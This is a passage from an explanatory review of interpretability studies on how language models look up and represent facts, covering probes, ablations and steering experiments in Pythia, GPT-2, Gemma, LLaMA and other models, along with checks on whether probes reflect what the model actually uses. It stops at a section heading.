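The input to L16H20 came mostly from MLP layers at the last name token, especially MLPs 8, 11 and 13. The team then turned L16H20 into a probe rather than continuing backwards through those layers.

### Replacing half of the model with a probe

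This mechanistic probe is computed from the head's weights and has one direction for each sport. It predicts the sport whose direction scores highest. The team applied it to the residual stream at the last name token, at the input to layer 16, and discarded everything in the model after that point.

Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, so a single linear map can do nearly everything the second half of the model does for this task. Part of the 2-point drop occurs because the probe is applied at a fixed position, while L16H20 attends to an earlier token in some names.

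Overfitting can't easily explain this result, because the team chose the head for its effect on the output rather than its accuracy as a probe.

The 98% refers to which sport ranks highest, not to the exact logits. The probe's only options are the three sports, so its results also don't show why the model names a sport instead of some other fact about the person.

### Moving the probe to earlier layers

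Once the probe could stand in for the rest of the model, the team used its accuracy as an internal metric and measured it at earlier and earlier layers. Accuracy was about 90% by layer 6 and had largely levelled off by about layer 8, so the model had mostly finished the lookup long before L16H20 read the result.

The team then tested how much of the early computation it could remove without losing this result, starting with the context. The example about Tiger Woods might have prompted the model to retrieve a sport, so the team ran the model on the names alone, with only a start-of-text marker before them. Probe accuracy dropped only a little, so the model apparently retrieves the sport whenever it processes an athlete's name, whether or not a later question needs it. The team calls this representation of the whole name a multi-token embedding, and a linear map can read facts about the person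 from it.

The related claim that early layers generally handle only local text has weaker support. Nanda and colleagues tested it by cutting off the earlier context of ordinary text and comparing the activations with those for the full text. Even in layer 0, the cosine similarity with a short context was often below 0.95, though still above 0.9. It was especially low at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of". Names seem to be an easy case because their meaning depends so much on the last few tokens.

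The model needs some attention to bring in the earlier tokens of a name, because the last token rarely identifies the athlete. Ablating the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1 severely impaired the lookup, but mean-ablating all attention from layer 2 onwards reduced accuracy only slightly. The first two layers therefore collect the name, and the later MLP layers at the last name token can do most of the lookup without more information from other positions.

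Each of these simplifications costs some accuracy, so the team also measured their combined effect.

| What remains of the model | Probe after layer 6 | Probe at a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model up to the probe | about 90% | 98%, at the input to layer 16 |
| Bare name, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94%, after layer 15 |
| The same, with MLP 1 also mean-ablated | 81% | 90%, after layer 15 |

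Partly for convenience, the team ended the lookup at layer 6, so it consists of MLPs 2 to 6. Accuracy improved fairly continuously as they included more layers, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They write that almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have been possible. A shorter circuit is easier to study but recalls fewer of the facts. The lookup is wrong for about 15% of the athletes when it stops at layer 6, compared with 6% when it continues to layer 15.

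This metric can miss some of a layer's effects, as it does with MLP 1. Removing MLP 1 lowers accuracy by only four percentage points, and replacing its output with the output for another athlete had little total effect on the logit difference. But a footnote in Google DeepMind's account of the MLP layers reports that MLP 1 seems to help the later heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to extract a sport. This affects the heads' keys, while the probe measures only what the heads would copy if they attended to the name. Patching between two athletes would also miss this effect, because both prompts name an athlete.

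The circuit becomes simpler still for athletes with two-token names. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so MLP 0 receives only the token's own embedding and works as a second embedding table. If the attention weights in the first two layers are also held fixed, the input to MLP 2 is the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. A stack of five MLP layers, extracted from Pythia rather than trained separately, takes this sum and gives the right sport 86% of the time.

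### Layers that introduce a fact and layers that amplify it

Tracing L16H20's input had pointed to MLPs 8, 11 and 13. But the probe can read most athletes' sports by layer 6, before any of these three layers has run. Google DeepMind's team suggests this is because the early MLP layers look up the sport and the later ones amplify it.

This example uses an invented athlete to show how both measurements can be right. The margin is the correct sport's probe score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong sport. The same wrong sport scores highest throughout.

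| Stage | Added to the margin | Margin afterwards | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MLP 2 | | −0.5 | wrong |
| MLPs 2 to 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | right |
| MLP 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | right |
| MLP 11 | 2.0 | 5.0 | right |
| MLP 13 | 3.0 | 8.0 | right |

MLPs 8, 11 and 13 contribute 7.0 of the 8.5 that the layers add to the logit difference, so an attribution based on that difference ranks them as most important. But MLPs 2 to 6 change the answer from wrong to right, and probe accuracy reflects only this change.

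The amplification account is plausible, but the team offers it as a hypothesis, and flat accuracy doesn't prove it. Accuracy would be just as flat if MLP 11 looked up the same athletes again from their names, without using the earlier result. A researcher could test this by removing the sport's three directions from the input to MLP 11 and checking whether it still writes the right sport. If MLP 11 only amplifies the earlier result, it should fail, unless the model also stores the sport along other directions.

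Amplification alone can't explain what happens after layer 6. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number never changes their order, but the probe's accuracy rises from about 90% to 98% between layer 6 and layer 16. Later layers therefore correct the scores for some athletes whose sport the probe had got wrong. Most of this improvement seems to happen by about layer 8, and MLP 8 may do some lookup as well as amplification.

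### Five metrics for one set of ablations

With the lookup reduced to five MLP layers, the researchers tried to explain their neurons. The simplest idea was that each important neuron detects combinations of name tokens by itself. A neuron that computes

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

is active only if both tokens are present. Pythia uses a smoother function called GELU, but it can do roughly the same thing. On this hypothesis, each neuron responds to several athletes, each athlete activates many neurons, and their outputs add up to the right facts while the errors mostly cancel. The five layers would then work in parallel, and none would need the output of another.

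To test this, Google DeepMind's team mean-ablated the path between each pair of MLP layers from 2 to 6. The heads that extract the sport still received each layer's normal direct output. The team recorded five metrics for each ablation.

| Metric | Measured at | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the L16H20 probe | Last name token, after layer 6 | Changes only if the top sport changes |
| Accuracy over the whole vocabulary | Output | Changes only if the top token changes |
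| Accuracy among the three sports | Output | Changes only if the top sport changes |
| Loss on the correct sport | Output | Continuous |
| KL divergence from the original predictions | Output | Continuous |

Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that start at MLP 2. Later layers therefore depend on earlier ones, which is evidence against the parallel account. Replacing activations with those from another athlete, rather than with the average, gave similar results.

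The loss and the KL divergence changed much more than any of the accuracies, as the team expected for a circuit in which many components each contribute a little to the answer.

The only internal metric in the comparison was probe accuracy, which had the same weakness as the two output accuracies, so the results don't show that output metrics are better than internal ones. The margin between the probe's scores would have been internal and continuous. The five metrics also measure different things. A drop in probe accuracy shows that the ablation damaged the sport information at the name by layer 6, while a rise in the KL divergence could come from damage to any part of the prediction, including the probability of words that aren't sports.

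The dependence between layers may also have a trivial explanation. If MLP 2 always doubled the surname's vector, for example, training would have fitted MLP 3 to the doubled vector. Removing MLP 2's contribution would then disrupt MLP 3 even if each layer did its own lookup. The researchers therefore regarded the ablations as only weak evidence against the parallel account and looked for other tests.

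One test used nine facts that Pythia knows about Michael Jordan, such as his sport, his team and the year he entered the NBA. If the same neurons recognise the name for every fact, a neuron that matters for one fact should matter for all. The researchers ablated each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 in turn and measured the log probability of each correct answer. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The only pair with a moderate correlation was his draft year and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covered only one athlete, and self-repair could distort the effects of single neurons, but the result is hard to reconcile with neurons that output everything the model knows about Jordan at once.

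### Using the probe to measure a combination

Another test asked how much of the combining happens in the neurons that write directly to the probe. For any number in the model, such as a neuron's activation or a probe score, the researchers defined its non-linear excess for "Michael Jordan" as

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

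Here E is the average over all names of that kind. The excess is 0 if the effects of the two tokens add. It is 1 if the quantity being measured is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, and −1 if that quantity is 1 when at least one token is present and 0 otherwise. About 100 first names and 100 surnames gave some 10,000 combinations to average over.

They calculated the excess before and after each neuron's GELU and kept the neurons where it increased. The increase measures how much combining the neuron itself does, rather than earlier layers. They multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the L16H20 probe, summed the products over all the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6, and compared the total with the excess of the probe score.

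The median ratio was about 23%, so most of the combination that the probe detects didn't arise in the last neuron before it. Many neurons that write the sport must be working with signals that earlier layers had already combined. The researchers consider this strong evidence against the simple account but are wary of relying on it, because the calculation takes differences of differences and required many subjective choices. They also set negative excess before the GELU to zero, which may discard something the model uses. Their attempts to account for this didn't bring the ratio near 100%.

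An output metric would have been hard to interpret here. Names such as "Michael Duncan" mostly don't belong to athletes the model learned about in training, so the model's next-token prediction could change for many reasons unrelated to the sport. The probe gives a comparable score for every combination of names.

### The baseball neuron

The computation was mostly spread over many neurons, but one had a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in MLP 5 was usually more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. If we pick a baseball player and an athlete from another sport at random, the neuron is more active on the baseball player's name 89.3% of the time (its ROC AUC), compared with 50% by chance.

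The neuron also affects the answer through L16H20, raising the logit for "baseball" and lowering the one for "football". Mean-ablating the neuron increased the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the neuron to zero instead raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57%. Part of the damage from zeroing comes from removing the neuron's average activation, which the rest of the model depends on.

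Ablating this one neuron among tens of thousands noticeably lowers the probability of the right answer, but the model still usually gets it right. Here the internal and output measurements agree that the neuron is important. The AUC shows which athletes the neuron responds to, and the loss shows that the model uses that response.

The neuron could be looking up baseball players or just amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it does at least some amplification. The input weights also partly align with the directions that favour baseball through L16H20. When the researchers removed all of these directions from the input weights, the AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron can still identify most baseball players from other information in the residual stream. That information might be the name itself or an early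 baseball signal that lies along other directions.

The researchers ran a follow-up experiment to exclude the second possibility, but the result was misleading. For each athlete, they removed the part of the activation that lay in the span of all the other athletes' activations. The neuron still identified baseball players with an AUC of about 60%, which at first seemed to show that it uses information unique to each person. But the other athletes' activations are noisy examples of any shared baseball direction, so their span may not contain that direction exactly, and removing the span can leave some of the shared signal behind. The researchers reported the experiment as a cautionary example.

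The name "baseball neuron" is also accurate only for lists of athletes. In news articles, the neuron was active in passages that resembled baseball reports, and sometimes for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it was active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". Someone could use its activation as a metric for baseball with prompts like those in the study, but not with ordinary text.

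### The quicker route

Looking back, Google DeepMind's team describes a shortcut that avoids most of the work on heads:

1. Train a logistic regression probe for the sport on the residual stream at the last name token.
2. Repeat this at each layer, and find the earliest layer where it does well on athletes outside the training set. In this study, that was about layer 6.
3. Take the subspace that the probe's directions span, and patch only that part of the activation with its value from another athlete.
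4. Check whether the model's output changes accordingly. If it does, later layers use something in that subspace.

Once the team knew that a few MLP layers turn name tokens into a linear representation of the sport, it had something to reverse-engineer, whatever the later attention heads did with that representation. It returned to the heads only afterwards, to make the argument more rigorous.

Analyzing the weights also explained how the model itself reads the sport. A trained direction might not show this, because it may differ from the direction that L16H20 uses.

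The causal check in steps 3 and 4 has known pitfalls, but the team thought they mattered less here because it hadn't optimised the subspace to change the output. The team also wasn't sure the check was essential. It argued that the way the model turns a name into a readable sport would be an interesting algorithm even if the model ignored the probe's directions and answered by some parallel route, which the team thought was unlikely and easy to test for. This argument is reasonable for a study of lookup, but it wouldn't support any claim about how the model answers the question.

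Trained probes also helped test a second hypothesis about the five MLP layers, called hash and lookup. When name vectors are summed, any neuron that adds up evidence for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" also responds to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". The first layers might therefore scramble the sum into a pattern unique to each full name, which later layers could use to look up the sport. In the purest version of the hypothesis, the scrambling would ignore what the model knows about the person, so a probe for the sport would do no better during the scrambling than before it, and would improve sharply afterwards.

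The researchers trained a new probe after each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers. It was already about 50% on the summed name vectors, compared with 33% for guessing, because some names contain a distinctive token. These results rule out pure scrambling. But accuracy jumped markedly between layers 4 and 5, only partly because of the baseball neuron, so some specialisation in lookup remains possible.

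Other measurements gave mixed support for hash and lookup. The MLP layers' outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones as early as MLP 1, which pure scrambling wouldn't predict. But the layers did process first names and surnames together to some extent. If a layer treated them separately, its average output for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would equal its average output for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale where 0 means the two averages are equal and 1 means they are no more alike than those for unrelated names, most of the layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers think hash and lookup is partly true but found this weaker version very hard to test.

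### What the researchers concluded

They report that they mostly failed at their ambitious goal of explaining the lookup neuron by neuron, and they stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They had only 1,500 facts for studying about 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers, which was little data for such a detailed question. They also tried small artificial networks that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. They could generate unlimited data for these networks but found them no easier to interpret.

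The researchers explain the failure by arguing that memorised facts have little structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out what George Brett played, so a network has to store the two facts separately and gains nothing from forming meaningful intermediate steps. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying what the resulting representation contains and how later layers use it. This is a sensible response to the failure, but one network and one kind of fact aren't enough evidence that lookup is uninterpretable in general. The researchers don't rule out that another method would succeed. They also acknowledge that if these layers are left unexplained, it may be hard to verify that we have found all the facts they add.

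In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had helped move him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He still rated the circuit analysis highly, while acknowledging his bias, and considered two techniques widely useful. One uses probes to distinguish the layers where information first appears from those that amplify it, and the other builds probes from a model's weights. But he had seen only a few scattered attempts by others to build on the work.

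## Internal measures of factual recall compared with the answers

The athlete study used only athletes whose sport the model named correctly, so it couldn't show what the probe does when the model is wrong. Other studies of factual recall compare a number from inside the model more directly with the answer. Sometimes the two change together, but in other cases the internal measure distinguishes right from wrong when the answer doesn't.

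### Attributes of the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". They used a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each, all of which the model completed correctly. To measure how much the model had retrieved about a subject, they computed an attribute rate:

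1. Take the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after a chosen layer.
2. Apply the unembedding matrix to it, as if this were the last layer, and list the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
3. Collect Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and remove common words. The attribute rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear in what remains.

For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The attribute rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. As with the athletes, early MLP layers do most of the retrieval. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

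To connect this with the answer, Geva and colleagues looked for extraction events, in which an attention layer's output at the final token, projected onto the vocabulary in the same way, ranks the model's eventual answer first. At least one layer did this on 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts. The model also answered the other 32% correctly, so a correct answer doesn't require an extraction event. Several layers could each raise the answer's logit without any of them ranking it first.

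Blocking the final token's attention to the subject for nine consecutive layers in GPT-2, or five in GPT-J, reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60% when those were middle or upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject also reduced the share of prompts with an extraction event to 30.2%. The internal measure and the output are therefore both evidence that the final token depends on information from the subject.

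The attribute rate is a less direct guide to the answer. When an extraction event occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own projection, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A few answers ranked far down the list could dominate that average, but a subject's top tokens can be full of related words without including the requested fact. The rate also counts any word that the Wikipedia paragraphs mention, whether or not it names a true attribute. Because the model answered all the prompts correctly, the experiment can't show whether the rate is lower when the model doesn't know the fact.

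### Which layers must attend to a name

Geva and colleagues blocked attention before the softmax, which also increases attention to the remaining tokens. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the subject before the softmax raises the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and this increase may cause some of the damage. Setting the subject's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.2, but usually makes the head's output smaller than normal.

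*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) used the second method on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The task was simpler than recalling a fact, because the prompt contained the answer: "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" The study used 100 names and five prompt templates.

To find out which layers can copy the name, they let its information reach the final token only within a window of layers:

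1. Run the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window and save the activation at the name.
2. Insert this activation into a run with a placeholder name, let the model compute through the window, and save the activation at the final token.
3. Insert that second activation into a fresh placeholder run at the end of the window, and let the model finish its answer.

Windows of 8 to 12 layers produced the right name in the second half of the model but never in the first. The largest contributions came from a group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end. Blocking attention to the name in these two groups also caused the most failures. These locations roughly match the middle-to-upper layers that Geva and colleagues found in older models, but copying a name and recalling a fact from the weights may use different layers.

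The other words in the prompt also mattered. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name, but let the final token still attend to everything, the model gave a different form of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five templates, it often failed to identify the person at all, and the late layers' attention from the final token to the name also fell sharply.

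He and his colleagues then set that attention back to its original value in each head, and nearly all the answers identified the right person again. This is good evidence that the fall in attention caused the failures. In the other three templates, attention changed little or not at all, but the model still sometimes gave the wrong form of the name, for example "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". A researcher who measured only attention to the name would miss these errors.

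Geva and colleagues acknowledge that when they block the final token from attending to the subject, information about the subject may still reach it through other words. The experiment by He and colleagues tested a similar route by blocking only the final token's attention to the name, and nearly all the answers were wrong. The other words therefore carried little information about the name, although more answers were right when a fitting description such as "a physicist" followed "Einstein". This suggests that such leakage is a small problem for copying in this one model.

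### Known and unknown names

A model may also represent whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse features of this kind in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

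separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, so that it couldn't just detect famous basketball players. The chosen "unknown" feature in the smaller model was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features were in the middle layers, starting at about layer 9 in the smaller model.

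The next experiment used attention as the internal metric. Ferrando and colleagues first applied activation patching to find heads that move facts from the name to the final token, as L16H20 does in Pythia. In the smaller Gemma model, two of these heads, L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. To test whether the features cause this difference, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. This is plausibly because the added direction changes the key at the name, and therefore how well that key matches the head's query.

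Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Their output metric was the number of refusals, such as a reply that the model doesn't have the information. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. For example, the model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction was added. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused to answer a question about a well-known player.

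These interventions were large, adding a vector with about twice the norm of the residual stream. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random features at the same strength. In a more convincing test, they added no vector and instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell substantially. This suggests that the chat model normally relies on that direction to refuse, although the sparse autoencoder that found it was trained on the base model. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

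It is less clear whether the change in attention explains the refusals. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention when the model was completing sentences but measured refusals when it was answering questions, and in the refusal experiments they also steered the tokens after the question. Other heads might read the "unknown" signal and trigger a refusal directly, whether or not the fact-extracting heads attend to the name. To test this, researchers could steer the model while holding the fact-extracting heads' attention at its normal level, much as He and colleagues restored it. If the model still refused, the refusal wouldn't depend on the fall in attention.

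The model's answers about its own knowledge can also disagree with these features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the smaller model tended to favour "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the "known" or "unknown" direction shifted the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" as expected, though only slightly for unknown names. The features therefore separated known from unknown names better than the model's direct answers did.

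A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. In a separate experiment on an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues kept only questions that the model tried to answer, and looked just before the answer for a feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The best feature had an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, so it helps predict errors but is far from reliable.

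### An intermediate answer

Some questions require a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could first recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do this without writing the intermediate step, using 45,595 such prompts of 52 types and three sizes of LLaMA-2.

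Their internal measure is a recall score for the unnamed person, taken at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'":

recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U), read at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here x is the residual stream after a chosen layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. To test the first step, Yang and colleagues compared this score with the score for a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller", or another relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, the score for "Stevie" should be higher on the original prompt.

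The second step needs an output to compare. They used the consistency between the model's predictions for the two-step prompt and for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

Here p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives high probability to the same tokens on both prompts. They moved x slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether consistency rose or fell.

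| Share of prompts, at the best layer | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song or similar item | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising recall raises consistency | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the intermediate entity more often, but raising this recall was no more likely to make their answers consistent than in smaller models. The third test also records only the direction of the change, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a large one. The consistency score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother still scores well if it gives that name on both prompts. This is deliberate, because the test is meant to measure whether the model uses the information it has about him, correct or not.

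The 71% for the smallest model needs some caution because it occurs at layer 31, the last layer when numbering starts at zero. There, the recall score is just the log probability that "Stevie" comes next in the text, and no later layer can use this information to find his mother. Even a somewhat lower score at an intermediate layer would be better evidence of a first step.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts when the comparison used another song or similar item. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but two unrelated tests that succeed 71% and 64% of the time would both succeed on about 45% of prompts. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence that the two steps work together, though this comparison is rough because the best layers differ. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. In the largest model, both tests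 succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types, and 64% is the rate expected if each test independently succeeded 80% of the time.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model combined two facts, because it may have seen the song and the mother's name together in training. To try to rule this out, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' training data, which was unavailable. They also excluded cases where the model could guess the answer from part of the question. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without stating the intermediate answer.

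Across 41 models, results depended heavily on the kind of intermediate fact. The best models succeeded on more than 80% of questions where that fact was a country, but only about 6% of those where it was a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better, and performance varied less between the kinds of question. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions involve a country as the intermediate fact, so the 80% figure is based on little data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

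This later study also found that models represented the intermediate entity more often on the types of question where they combined facts successfully. This supports using recall as an internal measure of the first step. But the correlation is across question types, and it may arise because countries are easier than years both to represent and to use.

### Hidden knowledge

An internal measure can also identify a right answer that the model doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

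K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The study calls knowledge hidden if a score computed from the model's internal activations gives a higher K than any score computed from its output probabilities. It used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it wasn't among them. Another language model judged which answers were right.

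The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the activations for a question together with a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", leaving out the length-adjusted probability:

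| Proposed answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, which probably explains why the model favours "BMW". The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so it would reject them all if it were used as a yes-or-no classifier with that threshold. K can be perfect even when the right answers score low, because it measures only how the probe ranks the answers.

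The probe had a higher average K than every output score for all four kinds of question in all three models. It beat the best output score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models were better at checking answers than at generating them. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't generated that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

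The gap could mean that the model stores facts it doesn't express, or that the probe learned something about the task from its labelled examples, such as which kinds of name tend to be right answers. To reduce that risk, Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data, so the probe couldn't memorise the answers. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training.

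They also trained the probe mostly on facts that the model seemed to have learned. They used 2,000 training questions for which the model's most likely answer was right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the model hasn't learned a fact, its activations may contain no information about which answer is right, so the probe can fit the labels only by learning other patterns. Training on facts the model has learned gives the probe a chance to learn how the model represents a right answer. Comparing answers to the same question also helps, because a signal of the question's difficulty can't favour one answer over another.

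These controls make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts itself, but they don't fully explain the gap. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples, while the output scores used none. A fairer comparison would train a small classifier on the three output scores with the same labels. By definition, hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible output score, and only three were tested.

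A more specific weakness of the 9% result is that the probe may have learned to rank answers higher when they are written as in Wikidata. The added answer came from Wikidata, while the wrong answers came from the model, and every right answer in training had also matched its Wikidata form exactly. Adding right answers from other questions as extra wrong candidates could test this. If the probe ranked those above the model's own wrong answers about as often as it did the added answer, the form of the name would explain much of the result.

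Some of this knowledge can be used to improve the model's answers. Using the probe to select among the 1,000 sampled answers gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer and 22.3% for the sampled answer with the highest probability. The probe's accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had been added whenever it was missing from the samples. This can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it suggests that the model often fails to generate the correct answer as a candidate.

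Later evidence doesn't depend on a probe. He et al. cite a 2026 study, also led by Gekhman, in which adding blank tokens alone significantly improved a model's ability to recall facts. Blank tokens contain no information about the answer, so the model must already have stored any fact that it recalled only when they were added.

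## When a property can be read but the output does not depend on it

In the studies of hidden knowledge, a probe sometimes ranked the right answer first when the model gave a wrong one. A circuit search that uses a probe score as its metric can likewise find components that don't affect the output.

Suppose the activation at one layer has two entries, a and b, and the model's output simply equals a. In the probe's training data, a and b always go together: both are 1 for landmarks in Italy and −1 for landmarks in France. Any mixture of the two with positive weights then classifies every landmark correctly. Suppose that training happens to give

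probe score = 0.6a + 0.8b

| Change to the activation | Change in probe score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Raise b by 2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Raise a by 2 | +1.2 | +2 |

A researcher who ranks components by their effect on the probe's score will put the one that writes b first, although that component has no effect on the output. The probe's perfect accuracy does not reveal this mistake, but a prompt on which the two features differ would. With a = 1 and b = −1, the score is −0.2, so the probe predicts France while the model outputs Italy.

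Steering along the probe's direction wouldn't reveal that the probe's larger weight is on a feature the model ignores. Adding 2 units along (0.6, 0.8) raises a by 1.2, so the output also rises by 1.2 and the probe passes the test.

### Early checks on probes

Researchers first worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading something the model had computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

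selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an older language model, a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech about as well as a linear probe did, but it was much better at learning the random labels. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. This check helps rule out probes that succeed by memorising, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the property. The probe in the two-feature example would pass easily, because a and b contain too little information to fit random labels for many landmarks.

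Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested use more directly in *Amnesic Probing*, by removing the property and measuring the effect on the output:

1. Train a linear classifier for the property on the model's activations.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the classifier's directions.
3. Repeat both steps until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and compare its predictions with the original ones.

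In BERT, the accuracy of a probe for a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property harmed the model's word predictions. Because any large change to the activations may do some damage, a control experiment removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The result is good evidence that being able to decode a property from the activations does not show that the model uses it.

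Even if removing a property damages the output, that doesn't show that the model used the property, because the procedure also removes whatever is correlated with it. In the two-feature example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves values of ±0.2 along (0.8, −0.6), which still separate Italy from France. The next round removes that direction too, which erases both features, and the output fails only because a is gone. If the output doesn't change, later layers may still be using a non-linear form of the property that the linear classifiers couldn't detect.

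### A probe that passed an intervention test

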